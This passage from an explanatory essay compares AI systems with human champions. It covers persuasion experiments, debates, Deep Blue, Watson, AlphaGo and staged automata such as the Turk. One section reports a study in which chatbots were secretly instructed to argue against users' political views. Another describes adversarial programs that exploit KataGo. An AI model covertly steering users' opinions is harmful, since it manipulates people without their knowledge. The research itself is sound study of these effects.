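where E is the desired average, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose the desired average is 50 words, and halfway through the experiment a model has averaged 60. Its target for the second half is (50 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 40 words, which would bring the overall average back to 50. In the actual experiment, the slowed AI finished with an average of 55 words.

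The unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The AI limited to slower, shorter messages tied with them (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Because participants were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the restrictions removed the AI's lead. But the experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. Testing long messages sent slowly and short messages sent at once would have separated the two effects.

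Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it could fit more claims into a conversation. The ordinary AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. Participants also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

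The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. The coached debaters made 54 per cent more claims, an increase of about 1.6 per conversation, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as they did but only tied with them. The debaters' individual claims seem to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better ones or fitted them more closely to what the other person had said.

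Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner got wrong. A debate judge who knew the subject might have penalised those errors.

### Does speed belong to the ability?

If the claim is that AI is better at persuading people in typed conversation, there is a good case for counting its speed. Nobody who uses a chatbot to campaign or raise money would make it wait 92 seconds. People also admire quick thinking in human debaters, who train to produce a lot of evidence under time pressure. Typing faster would not have been enough for the debaters to match the AI, because they would still have had to think of 37 relevant claims in about 15 minutes.

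The best argument against counting speed is that "a better persuader" normally means someone who finds better things to say. When the AI could say only as much as the debaters, it did no better than they did. The experiment's rules also increased the AI's advantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent people from using AI-generated text, so a debater with eight hours of research had to retype every prepared argument, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Most public debates give each side equal speaking time, and one of the AI's typical messages would take about two minutes to say at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute.

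Whether the AI's speed should count depends on what someone wants to conclude from the win. It should count in a prediction about how chatbots will affect people's opinions in text, since the people they talk to will experience that speed, but not as evidence of better judgement about arguments. A similar dispute arose over Watson's speed on the *Jeopardy!* buzzer. Speed can't be the AI's only strength, though, because even the slowed version tied with some of the world's best debaters, who had prepared for weeks and studied its methods.

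### Donations and lasting effects

Participants can change a rating on a scale without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would donate money. Participants talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers about the charity Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

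Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, about three times the increase. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. This is stronger evidence than a change in stated opinion, but £1 that someone has just received is easy to give away, and regular donations from their own income might be much harder to get. The canvassers also had to work by text, where much of what makes them effective in person may not help.

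In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered the questions about policy, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI ahead by 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision made about four and a half months later. The AI's advantage was therefore mostly in changing what people said immediately after the conversation, although a small part of it lasted.

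### Debates in which both sides argue

In those experiments, the AI was trying to persuade the participants themselves. In a formal debate, the opponent's job is to resist, and someone else decides who won. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, in this format. The model took part in 100 six-turn written debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were.

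Llama won 256 of 500 judgements (51.2 per cent), with five ratings for each of 100 debates, and ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. The 95 per cent interval is about 47 to 56 per cent if the raters of each debate judged independently, and wider if they tended to agree. The model and the human debaters were about equally successful on average, but the data can't exclude a modest advantage for either.

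The raters generally scored Llama higher than people on presentation, including clarity and confidence, and about the same as people on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. Project Debater had the opposite reputation, for strong facts and weak delivery, although Llama's debates were written, so voice and timing played no part.

Raters' own opinions tended to move towards whichever side they thought had won, which gives some support to scoring debates by vote swing. But the cause could run in either direction, because people may decide that a speaker won after coming to agree with that speaker.

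Llama's near tie is compatible with the larger AI lead that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Their study used mostly newer models and measured something else, and its persuaders faced no opponent trying to win over the same person. Running both tests with the same models and debaters would show how much each difference matters, but nobody has done this yet.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people each debate an assigned side of an issue against either GPT-4 or another participant. Each debate allowed four minutes for an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. In some debates, the opponent received personal details such as the participant's age, education and politics.

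When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than in an ordinary human debate. Salvi and colleagues also report this as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time, leaving out ties, because odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 1.812 / 2.812, or 0.644. This doesn't mean GPT-4 changed 64 per cent of people's minds, and in most conditions participants moved slightly towards the side they had been told to argue. Without the personal details, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over people.

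Salvi and colleagues originally reported that the personal details made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. In September 2026 they withdrew this claim in an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected comparison has a p-value of 0.07, so it remains unclear whether the details helped. The finding that GPT-4 was more persuasive than people when it had the details still stands.

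GPT-4 also wrote less than its human opponents, because the researchers had told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage. The results therefore fit the throughput test fairly well. A model that writes briefly can at least match ordinary people, but long, detailed messages may explain why later models were so far ahead of experts.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these experiments paid people to talk with a persuader. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. It had no human persuaders, so it was not a contest, but it bears directly on whether the contest results apply to everyday life.

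The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other people used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks. At the end, some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

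Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's attitudes ordinarily vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that the covert persuasion would shift a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and that the open conversation would shift it by 21 points.

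One reason is that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When it did come up, the chatbot typically used 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard its arguments more than twice as often but were no more persuaded.

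Timing may also account for some of the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people had heard the covert arguments days or weeks before. Among people who'd had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, nearly three times the overall figure. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this as cause and effect, because people chose their own conversations, but the pattern fits the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues observed.

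A company could instruct its chatbot to argue harder or more often, but people might notice. Even with the restrained version, users were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it. The study tested only one issue and one way of changing the chatbot's behaviour, so other methods might work better. Still, its results are a good reason not to multiply the effect of one paid conversation by the number of people who use chatbots to estimate their overall influence.

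### From text to speech

None of the comparisons with human experts involved speaking to a live audience. Fortune (2019) said debate is difficult for machines partly because it requires "emotive elocution", which a typed conversation doesn't test. Speech also limits how many claims a machine can make in a given time. A human speaker's reputation, voice and presence might also help them persuade, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found only small benefits from video over text in political messages.

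Some experiments have used speech, but without human persuaders for comparison. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with a language model about feminism. The model argued for one side in some conversations and took no side in others, but people's opinions moved in favour of feminism even when it took no side. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a model that spoke its replies was more persuasive than a control conversation, but only 24 people took part by audio, and they could read a transcript during the conversation.

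The technology for a public rematch exists. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, which can take part in full-length competitive policy debates, including against people, using a synthetic voice and an animated face. Expert debate coaches preferred the cases it built. But as of early December 2026, no current language model seems to have debated a champion aloud in public.

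Recent live events have had other aims. In Beijing on 18 October 2026, two teams, each with two doctoral students and two AI agents, debated whether people still need to learn programming. Beijing Daily (2026) reports that the judges favoured one team and the audience the other, so the organisers declared a draw. Bu Dongbo, one of the organisers, said they had mixed the teams to explore how people and AI work together. The student named best debater said it was hard to plan tactics with a partner whose next sentence he couldn't predict. In Jiaxing, China, a person debated an AI robot on 25 November in an exhibition round about how to train young officials. China.com (2026) describes the person's real-life examples and emotional appeal but reports no winner.

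## Beating champions under fixed rules: chess, Jeopardy! and Go

Chess, Go and *Jeopardy!* have fixed rules, so judges' impressions can't distort the score, although luck still can. The rules don't establish the other four premises, which are authorship, comparison, task and transfer.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

IBM spent a year improving Deep Blue after Kasparov beat it in 1996. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that the new version had 512 specialised chips and examined roughly 200 million positions a second, about twice as many as before. In its usual three minutes per move, it could examine about 36 billion positions. The machine followed possible sequences of moves and replies, then chose among them using an evaluation function, a formula for scoring positions. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full-time testing the machine and improving its chess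 knowledge.

Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six in the rematch, held in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997. He lost 3½ to 2½. Schaeffer and Plaat's account of the games shows that the score could easily have been different.

| Game | Result | What might have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kasparov won | Deep Blue missed a draw after the exchange of queens |
| 2 | Deep Blue won | Kasparov resigned when he could have drawn |
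| 3 | Draw | Kasparov gave up a pawn from a dominating position |
| 4 | Draw | Kasparov missed at least one win |
| 5 | Draw | Kasparov had the advantage, but Deep Blue escaped with perpetual check |
| 6 | Deep Blue won | Kasparov blundered on move seven and resigned after 19 moves |

If Kasparov had held the draw in game 2, the match would have finished 3–3. If he had also won game 4, he would have won the match. Schaeffer and Plaat, both computer scientists, thought he had played the better chess but failed to take his opportunities.

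### Did a person choose the moves?

Kasparov suspected that IBM had let people make some of Deep Blue's moves. In game 2, Deep Blue could have attacked with its queen and won material. Instead it played a quiet bishop move, Be4, which left Kasparov with no counterplay. He believed that only the world's best players could find such a move, and later wrote that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger". Yet at the end of the same game it overlooked a draw that he called easy, and he could not see how one computer could do both.

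Schaeffer and Plaat thought it was obvious to chess programmers why Deep Blue found Be4 but missed the draw. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on Be4. It had first rated the queen move highest, but a deeper search showed that Kasparov would get good compensation for the lost material, so it continued searching. The bishop move kept the gains without giving him that compensation. All of this was within Deep Blue's search depth, but the draw was slightly beyond it. They added that the draw may not have been so easy to find, since Kasparov missed it too.

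This explanation is convincing because it accounts for the strong move and the mistake in the same way. It also shows how hard it is to tell from a move what produced it. Deep Blue's 44th move in game 1 also looked strange, and *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* attributes it to a reported software bug.

Kasparov wanted printouts of the machine's calculations, and complained in *Time* two weeks after the match that he still didn't have the complete set. IBM later published logs of the games. Such logs can show that the program considered a move, how it scored the alternatives and how long it took. But they can't completely rule out tampering, because they came from IBM, the party accused of it. An independent referee could have provided better evidence by recording the calculations as they happened, or by giving the machine the same position again to see whether it chose the same move.

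Nobody produced evidence of cheating, and Kasparov eventually withdrew the suspicion. *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine* (Schaeffer, 2017), a review of Kasparov's book about the match, quotes him as saying that for years he answered "I don't know" when asked whether Deep Blue cheated, but that his answer was now "no".

People contributed openly to Deep Blue's play by preparing its library of openings. Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* quotes Kasparov's later explanation of his disastrous seventh move in game 6. He knew the move allowed a strong knight sacrifice, but expected Deep Blue not to play it because computers didn't give up a piece without calculating a concrete return. Deep Blue immediately took a pawn with the knight, and he concluded that its team of grandmasters had already put the sacrifice in the library. Schaeffer and Plaat had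 guessed that he played two moves in the wrong order.

If Kasparov is right, a person chose the most important move of the deciding game, which makes that game weaker evidence of what Deep Blue could work out by itself. This matters less than it might seem, because human champions also memorise openings that their assistants have prepared, and Deep Blue still had to win from the resulting position.

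### What six games can show

Kasparov and Deep Blue drew half their games. If two equally strong players also draw half the time, each has a one in four chance of winning each game. A player then gets two half-points with probability ¼, one with probability ½ and none with probability ¼, which are the same as the chances of getting two heads, one or none from two coin tosses. A six-game match is therefore like 12 tosses, and a score of 3½ is like seven heads.

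- The probability of exactly six heads, a tied match, is 924/4096, or 22.6 per cent.
- The other 77.4 per cent divides equally, so each player wins the match 38.7 per cent of the time.

A machine exactly as good as Kasparov would have beaten him in almost two matches out of five. If Kasparov had been better than Deep Blue by enough to average 3½ points out of six, Deep Blue would still have had about a 19 per cent chance of winning, according to the same calculation with a biased coin. It would take nearly 70 games to establish that the edge implied by a 3½–2½ score is real.

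The calculation treats the games as independent, which they probably weren't. Kasparov wrote that game 2 "left a scar" in his memory and disturbed his concentration for the rest of the match. The last four games are therefore weaker evidence of his ordinary strength than four games played on separate occasions would be. This doesn't make the loss unfair, because a human opponent can have the same effect.

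Six games were enough to show that Deep Blue could compete with the world champion, because a much weaker machine would probably not have scored 3½ points. Later matches suggest that computers had become roughly as strong as the best players but not yet much stronger. Kasparov drew 3–3 with the program Deep Junior in 2003, and it was 2006 before Deep Fritz beat another world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4–2. These were different programs on different hardware, so their results don't show how Deep Blue itself would have done.

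### The conditions and the refused rematch

IBM was both Kasparov's opponent and the sponsor of the match, so it paid the officials. Schaeffer and Plaat did not doubt the officials' integrity, but agreed that the arrangement was a reasonable cause for concern. They noted that the same arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won. Kasparov wrote that he had accepted the conditions and that the fault was his.

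A more serious problem with the comparison is that Kasparov and IBM could not prepare equally. Anyone could buy collections of grandmaster games, so IBM could study Kasparov's whole career. He had seen almost nothing of the new machine, which IBM developed in secret. According to the Centre for Computing History's *IBM's Deep Blue beats Gary Kasparov at chess*, he accused the company of building a machine specifically to beat him. That alone is no objection, since chess players often prepare for particular opponents, but normally both players can do so.

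Kasparov also prepared badly. He followed the conventional advice for playing computers, which was to avoid early confrontation and wait for the machine to make positional mistakes, so he chose openings that he rarely played against people. The advice worked in game 1 and then failed. Schaeffer and Plaat list his choice of openings among the reasons he lost. Deep Blue may therefore have faced a somewhat weaker player than the Kasparov who had just won a tournament against the world's elite.

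Kasparov challenged IBM to ten more games over 20 days, with an independent organiser, and wanted to see the logs of ten Deep Blue games beforehand. These terms would have dealt with most of the complaints about conditions, but the result could still have been due to chance. If two players were equal, a given player would score 7½–2½ or better about 2 per cent of the time, and 7–3 or better nearly 6 per cent of the time.

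IBM refused a rematch and retired the machine. Keene (1997), in *Blue funk*, quotes the company's spokesperson as saying, "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on." The comparison is poor because one ascent proves that somebody has climbed a mountain, while one narrow win doesn't show which player is stronger. Deep Blue also hadn't played other leading grandmasters. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Anatoly Karpov's positional style, for example, might have given it trouble.

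Schaeffer wrote in 2017 that Deep Blue had no general ability to solve problems. Chess has a small board, fixed rules, and no chance or hidden information, and each program of this type that beat a champion took years of work on a single game. Deep Blue's win showed that a machine could play superb chess without the other abilities that superb human players normally have.

### How Watson buzzed

*Jeopardy!* looked like a much better test of general ability, although winning also depends on pressing a button before two rivals do. Its clues cover almost any subject and contain puns, hints and allusions. According to *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2013), systems for answering open-ended questions were extremely poor when IBM began the project.

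Gondek (2010), in *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!*, explains how this worked with a computer on the stage:

1. The clue appeared on the board, and Watson received it as text at the same moment. Watson could not see or hear.
2. While the host read the clue aloud, Watson searched for answers and estimated the probability that its best one was correct.
3. When the host finished, an operator opened the buzzers. A light came on for the human players, and Watson received an electronic signal.
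4. If Watson was confident enough, it triggered a mechanical thumb that pressed an ordinary *Jeopardy!* buzzer.

The first player to press after the buzzers open gets to answer. A correct response adds the clue's value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and lets the other players try.

A *Jeopardy!* player who presses the buzzer too early is locked out for about a quarter of a second, according to *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (Markoff, 2011). Reacting to the signal light takes roughly a fifth of a second, so the best players listen to the host and try to press just as the last word ends. Watson couldn't anticipate the signal, but when it was very confident it could press within 10 milliseconds of receiving it. To beat it then, a person had to guess the timing to within those 10 milliseconds and risk being locked out.

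### When to risk an answer

Watson normally tried to buzz when its confidence was above about 50 per cent. Several former contestants who played practice games against Watson objected that this threshold was too low. At exactly 50 per cent, answering leaves a player's score unchanged on average, because the player is as likely to gain the value of the clue as to lose it. But staying silent gives the other players a better chance to score.

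Tesauro and colleagues worked out what this implies for a human player early in a game. Let *c* be the player's confidence, *G* the increase in the chance of winning the game after a correct answer, and *N* the (negative) change from letting the others play the clue. A wrong answer costs about *G*, and the others can then play the clue as well. Buzzing is worthwhile if

cG + (1 − c)(N − G) ≥ N,

which simplifies to

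c ≥ G / (2G − N).

For a $1,000 clue in the first round, their simulations put *G* at about 3.25 percentage points and *N* at about −0.96. The threshold is then 3.25 / 7.46, or 43.6 per cent, so it can be right to answer even when the answer is slightly more likely to be wrong. They thought 50 per cent may still have been prudent for Watson, because it was a little overconfident in this range and its wrong answers often helped opponents find the right one.

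Inside Science reported that the confidence Watson needed to buzz fell when it was behind and rose when it was ahead, with the large changes coming near the end of a game. Suppose the human players have $13,000 and $6,600, and one $2,000 clue remains before the final round. If Watson had slightly less than $13,000, it would buzz at 12 per cent confidence, because a correct answer would put it in the lead. If it had slightly more, it would need 65 per cent confidence, to avoid losing its lead.

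### How speed becomes money

Tesauro and colleagues estimated how often Watson won the buzz when the human players also tried to answer, though they did not publish reaction times. Three equally fast players would each win a third of the time. Their estimates for Watson were about 80 per cent against two average contestants, about 73 per cent against two champions, and 70 per cent against players of the standard of Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter.

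To see what such an advantage is worth, suppose two players each know 80 per cent of the answers, independently of each other, and never answer wrongly. All 60 clues in their game are ordinary clues, worth $54,000 in total.

- Both know the answer to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent of the clues, worth $34,560.
- Each is the only one to know a further 16 per cent, worth $8,640.
- If they are equally fast, each gets half the shared clues and finishes with $25,920.
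- If one of them wins 70 per cent of the shared clues, the faster player gets $24,192 + $8,640 = $32,832 and the slower one $10,368 + $8,640 = $19,008.

Speed alone has produced a lead of $13,824. More generally, if each player knows a share *k* of the answers and the faster player wins a share *s* of the contested clues, the lead is *k*²(2*s* − 1) times the money available. Because *k* is squared, speed matters most when both players know many of the answers. If each knew only 40 per cent of them, the lead would be $3,456.

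The slower player might lose even with more knowledge. If that player knew every answer and the faster one still knew 80 per cent, the faster player would win by $30,240 to $23,760.

If a second slow rival with equal knowledge joined the game and the machine still won 70 per cent of contested clues, it would average about $30,800 a game and each rival $11,400. Over two games, the totals would be roughly $61,500, $22,800 and $22,800. In their two-game match in February 2011, Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. The resemblance is partly luck, because the example leaves out wrong answers and the special clues on which players bet. But it shows that a machine could win by a large margin without knowing more than its rivals.

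### Was the buzzer unfair?

In Markoff's *New York Times* report, Jennings and Rutter both said that Watson's skill with the button was not necessarily an unfair advantage. Rutter added, "I beat Watson a couple of times." Jennings sounded less relaxed in the passage quoted in Information Today's *IBM’s Watson Defeats Humans in Jeopardy! Battle* (2011). He said that games between people are "more often won by the fastest thumb than the fastest brain", and that an electromagnetic thumb magnified this advantage. He had known he would need luck, he said, because nobody could beat the computer on speed.

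The two reports are compatible, since an advantage can decide a game without breaking its rules. Gondek, who worked on Watson, rightly stressed that people can and do buzz faster than its best possible reaction, but they need good timing on every clue to keep doing it. Markoff reports that Watson beat its opponents to the buzzer on 24 of 30 clues in one round.

Timing has always been part of *Jeopardy!*. In *Jeopardy Champion*, former winner Keany recalls that in her second game she knew about 40 per cent more answers than she was able to win, because a rival was better with the buzzer. Jennings and Rutter had presumably benefited from the same skill against many slower players, so it would be odd to discount it only when a machine has it. This seems a good reply if the claim is that Watson was the best *Jeopardy!* player.

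IBM wanted to show that a machine could understand questions in ordinary language. Watson's speed on the buzzer is not evidence of that, but speed alone doesn't explain its win either. If Watson had buzzed first on every clue and been right half the time, its average gain would have been zero. To benefit from its speed, it had to answer accurately and judge reliably when its answers were accurate.

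A better comparison would have given all three players the same clues to answer in writing, with no race. The final clue of each game works this way, but the match had only two of these, and Watson got one wrong. The category was "U.S. Cities" and the answer was Chicago, whose airports are named after a Second World War hero and a battle, but Watson answered Toronto. David Ferrucci, who led the project, told Markoff that Watson had given the category title little weight because such titles are often a poor guide to the type of answer. Watson's confidence was low, and it bet only $947.

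### Betting and practice

Watson also gained a great deal from strategy. Each game has three Daily Doubles hidden behind ordinary squares. The player who uncovers one chooses how much to bet and is the only one allowed to answer. Watson used records of about 3,000 past episodes to calculate where the Daily Doubles were likely to be, and updated the probabilities as players uncovered the board. In simulated two-game matches against top champions, Tesauro and colleagues found that choosing squares this way, with some smaller refinements, raised Watson's win rate from 62 to 71 per cent.

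Human contestants bet too cautiously. On the last Daily Double of a game they staked $2,870 on average, although the best bet according to simulations was $6,220. Tesauro and colleagues estimate that these errors lowered players' chance of winning by 3 to 4 percentage points, while Watson lost about a quarter of a point per bet. Watson won about half its simulated games with simple rules for betting and choosing squares, and about 70 per cent with its full set of strategies. Calculating bets is useful outside quiz shows, but it is a different ability from understanding language.

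The practice games are better evidence of Watson's strength than the televised match. Between October 2009 and March 2010, Watson won 47 of 73 games against typical contestants. An improved version then won 39 of 55 against players who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's Tournament of Champions. That is 71 per cent (95 per cent interval about 58 to 81), compared with the third of games each player would win if all three were equal. One former contestant, Greg Lindsay, beat Watson three times. On these figures, Watson was a clear favourite for the televised match in February 2011, but a loss would not have been very surprising.

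Keany counts the practice as an unfair advantage because IBM's engineers could study each defeat and improve the machine, whereas contestants leave the show after a loss. The objection has some force, although Jennings had played at least 75 games on television. The organisers also left out clues that used sound or pictures, as they do for contestants with impaired hearing or sight. This was reasonable, but the win is therefore evidence of the machine's ability only on clues a player can read.

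### AlphaGo and what came after

Go has far more possible moves than chess, so searching as widely as Deep Blue did would not have worked. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and estimate who was winning, and searched only the most promising lines. It learned from records of human games and by playing against itself. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016.

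By itself, the 4–1 score is only moderately strong evidence that AlphaGo was the better player. An equal player would win at least four of five games about 19 per cent of the time, the same chance as getting at least four heads in five tosses of a fair coin (6 in 32). Unlike IBM, DeepMind kept its program playing. Around the end of 2016, an improved version won all 60 of its fast online games against leading professionals. A player with a true win rate below 95 per cent would have less than a one in 20 chance of such a run. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by 3–0.

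DeepMind then trained a version without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and learned by playing itself. It beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. This makes it hard to credit the machine's success to the people whose games AlphaGo was first trained on.

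These results left no real doubt that machines had overtaken people at Go as people normally play it, but they did not show that such programs play well against every kind of opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source program that uses methods similar to AlphaGo's. Their program beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, although it was poor at ordinary Go. It won by getting KataGo to leave a large ring of stones open to capture. Strong human players could learn the method and win without a computer's help.

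This finding is about KataGo. DeepMind had retired AlphaGo by then, so nobody can say whether Lee could have beaten it this way. But the finding shows how the transfer premise can fail even when the board, the rules and the opponent's aim stay the same, because beating the best players had tested these programs only against good moves.

### Full marks

More recent contests have given machines and people the same problems to solve instead of having them play each other. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Like chess, programming fits what Slonim and colleagues called AI's "comfort zone", because a computer can run each solution and check the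 output.

The scoring is therefore sound, but the comparison is less direct than it looks. An ICPC team has three students who share one computer, so part of their skill is deciding who uses it when. An AI system can work on many problems, or make many attempts at one problem, at once. Like the AI persuaders' speed, this is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that the system is better than a good student at each step.

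In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had scored 100 per cent on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as AFP reports in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026) notes that seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, so the systems matched the top 1 per cent of a group of very able teenagers. Unlike a match against an opponent, the contest has a maximum score, so it cannot show whether the systems were better than those seven contestants or which of the two systems was stronger.

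Research problems have no such ceiling either, and AI companies have moved on to them. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to this in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that the companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

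For most of the history of mathematics, the proxy worked well. Solving a famous problem usually required new ideas, which other mathematicians learned from the proof. If a machine finds a proof that nobody can follow, the problem is still solved, but people have learned much less. Mathematicians can use a correct theorem in further work without understanding why it is true. They may also extract the ideas from a machine's proof later, as chess and Go players have learned from computers' games. Neither point fully answers the medallists, because a company that wants only the solution has little reason to help people understand it.

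## Staging: hidden operators, scripted lines and edited output

Kasparov suspected that people had chosen some of Deep Blue's moves, though he eventually withdrew the accusation. At other public events, people did do part of the machine's work, sometimes without telling the audience. To judge how much of the result came from the machine, we need to know what those people did and when.

### A scale of human help

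People build every machine, so the scale below counts only their help with a particular performance.

1. *None.* Someone switches the machine on, and it meets a new opponent with its ordinary settings.
2. *Preparation beforehand.* People store moves, write lines or give instructions before the event. Deep Blue's library of openings belongs here, as do Project Debater's scripted greeting and stock text.
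3. *Selection or editing of output.* The machine produces the material, but people choose which parts the audience gets, or cut and reword them.
4. *Live operation.* A person out of sight controls the machine during the event.

The scale records when people help, which doesn't always show how much they contribute. A robot that recites a speech someone wrote the night before received help only during preparation, but it deserves less credit for the words than a language model whose speech an editor shortened. A machine can also receive different kinds of help with different abilities. For example, a robot might walk unaided while a person speaks for it.

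### How the Turk hid its player

The Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen first exhibited his chess-playing Turk in 1770. A life-size figure in Turkish dress sat behind a chest with a chessboard on top, and it won most of its games. Before each game the exhibitor opened the chest to show machinery that seemed to leave no room for a person.

Robert Willis, later a professor at Cambridge, worked out how a person could hide there. Willis (1821), in *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player*, studied the exhibitions that a later owner, Johann Maelzel, gave in England. The chest had a small cupboard, a large cupboard and a drawer beneath them. Willis proposed this sequence:

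1. The player waits in the large cupboard. The exhibitor opens the small one and holds a candle at its back door. Light glimmers through the machinery, so the spectators can tell that nobody is behind it.
2. The exhibitor locks that back door and takes his time getting the chessmen out of the drawer. Meanwhile the player moves behind the machinery in the small cupboard, where a screen hides him. His legs fit behind the drawer, which is shorter than the chest.
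3. The exhibitor opens the large cupboard at the front and back. It is now almost empty.
4. He turns the chest round and lifts the figure's clothes, but keeps the small cupboard's back door locked.
5. He closes everything and pretends to adjust the machinery while the player climbs into the figure. The player watches the board through the Turk's waistcoat and puts his own left arm inside the Turk's.

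Spectators came away believing that they had seen the whole interior at once, when nearly half of it had been out of sight.

Willis had good evidence that the machinery was only for show. Maelzel, the exhibitor, always opened the doors in the same order, though the order would not have mattered if he had nothing to hide. He let people see the wheels only when they were still. The winding key was stronger evidence, because it seemed to make the same number of turns each time, however many moves the Turk had played. Maelzel sometimes wound it once for 63 moves and sometimes rewound it after seven, three or none. A spring that had just driven 63 moves would need more winding than one that had driven none, so the key was probably not attached to a spring.

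Willis also argued that no mechanism could play chess, because it "cannot usurp and exercise the faculties of mind". Deep Blue shows that this was wrong, but the evidence of the doors and the key doesn't depend on it. Willis sensibly concluded only that a hidden player was probable, since showing that a person could fit inside doesn't prove that one was there. There was a hidden player, but Willis was wrong about the position. The player stayed in the chest, followed the game using magnets and moved the Turk's arm with levers.

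### Where Poe's argument fails

The Turk's secret came out in France in 1834. Cornhill Magazine's *The Automaton Chess-Player* reports that Mouret, a skilled player who had once worked for the Turk's proprietor, sold it to a magazine. Two years later Edgar Allan Poe, who had seen the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, still treated the question as open in his essay *Maelzel's Chess Player*. Poe thought he could prove by logic alone that a mind directed the Turk, and he calls this "a mathematical demonstration, a priori" in the extract that ExplorePAHistory reprints.

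Poe was wrong to conclude that a machine could not play chess. Comparing the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine, he argued that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no particular chess move has to follow, since the opponent may do anything. But a machine only needs a rule that gives it some move in every position, such as "list the legal moves alphabetically and play the first." A set of wheels could in principle follow that rule, taking the opponent's moves as new data. The rule produces terrible chess, and Deep Blue followed a much better one.

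He also argued that a true machine would always win, because anyone who could make a machine play could extend the same principle until it won every game. Since the Turk sometimes lost, he concluded that it could not be a machine. He confused a method for finding good moves with a method for finding perfect ones. Deep Blue won its 1997 match despite losing a game.

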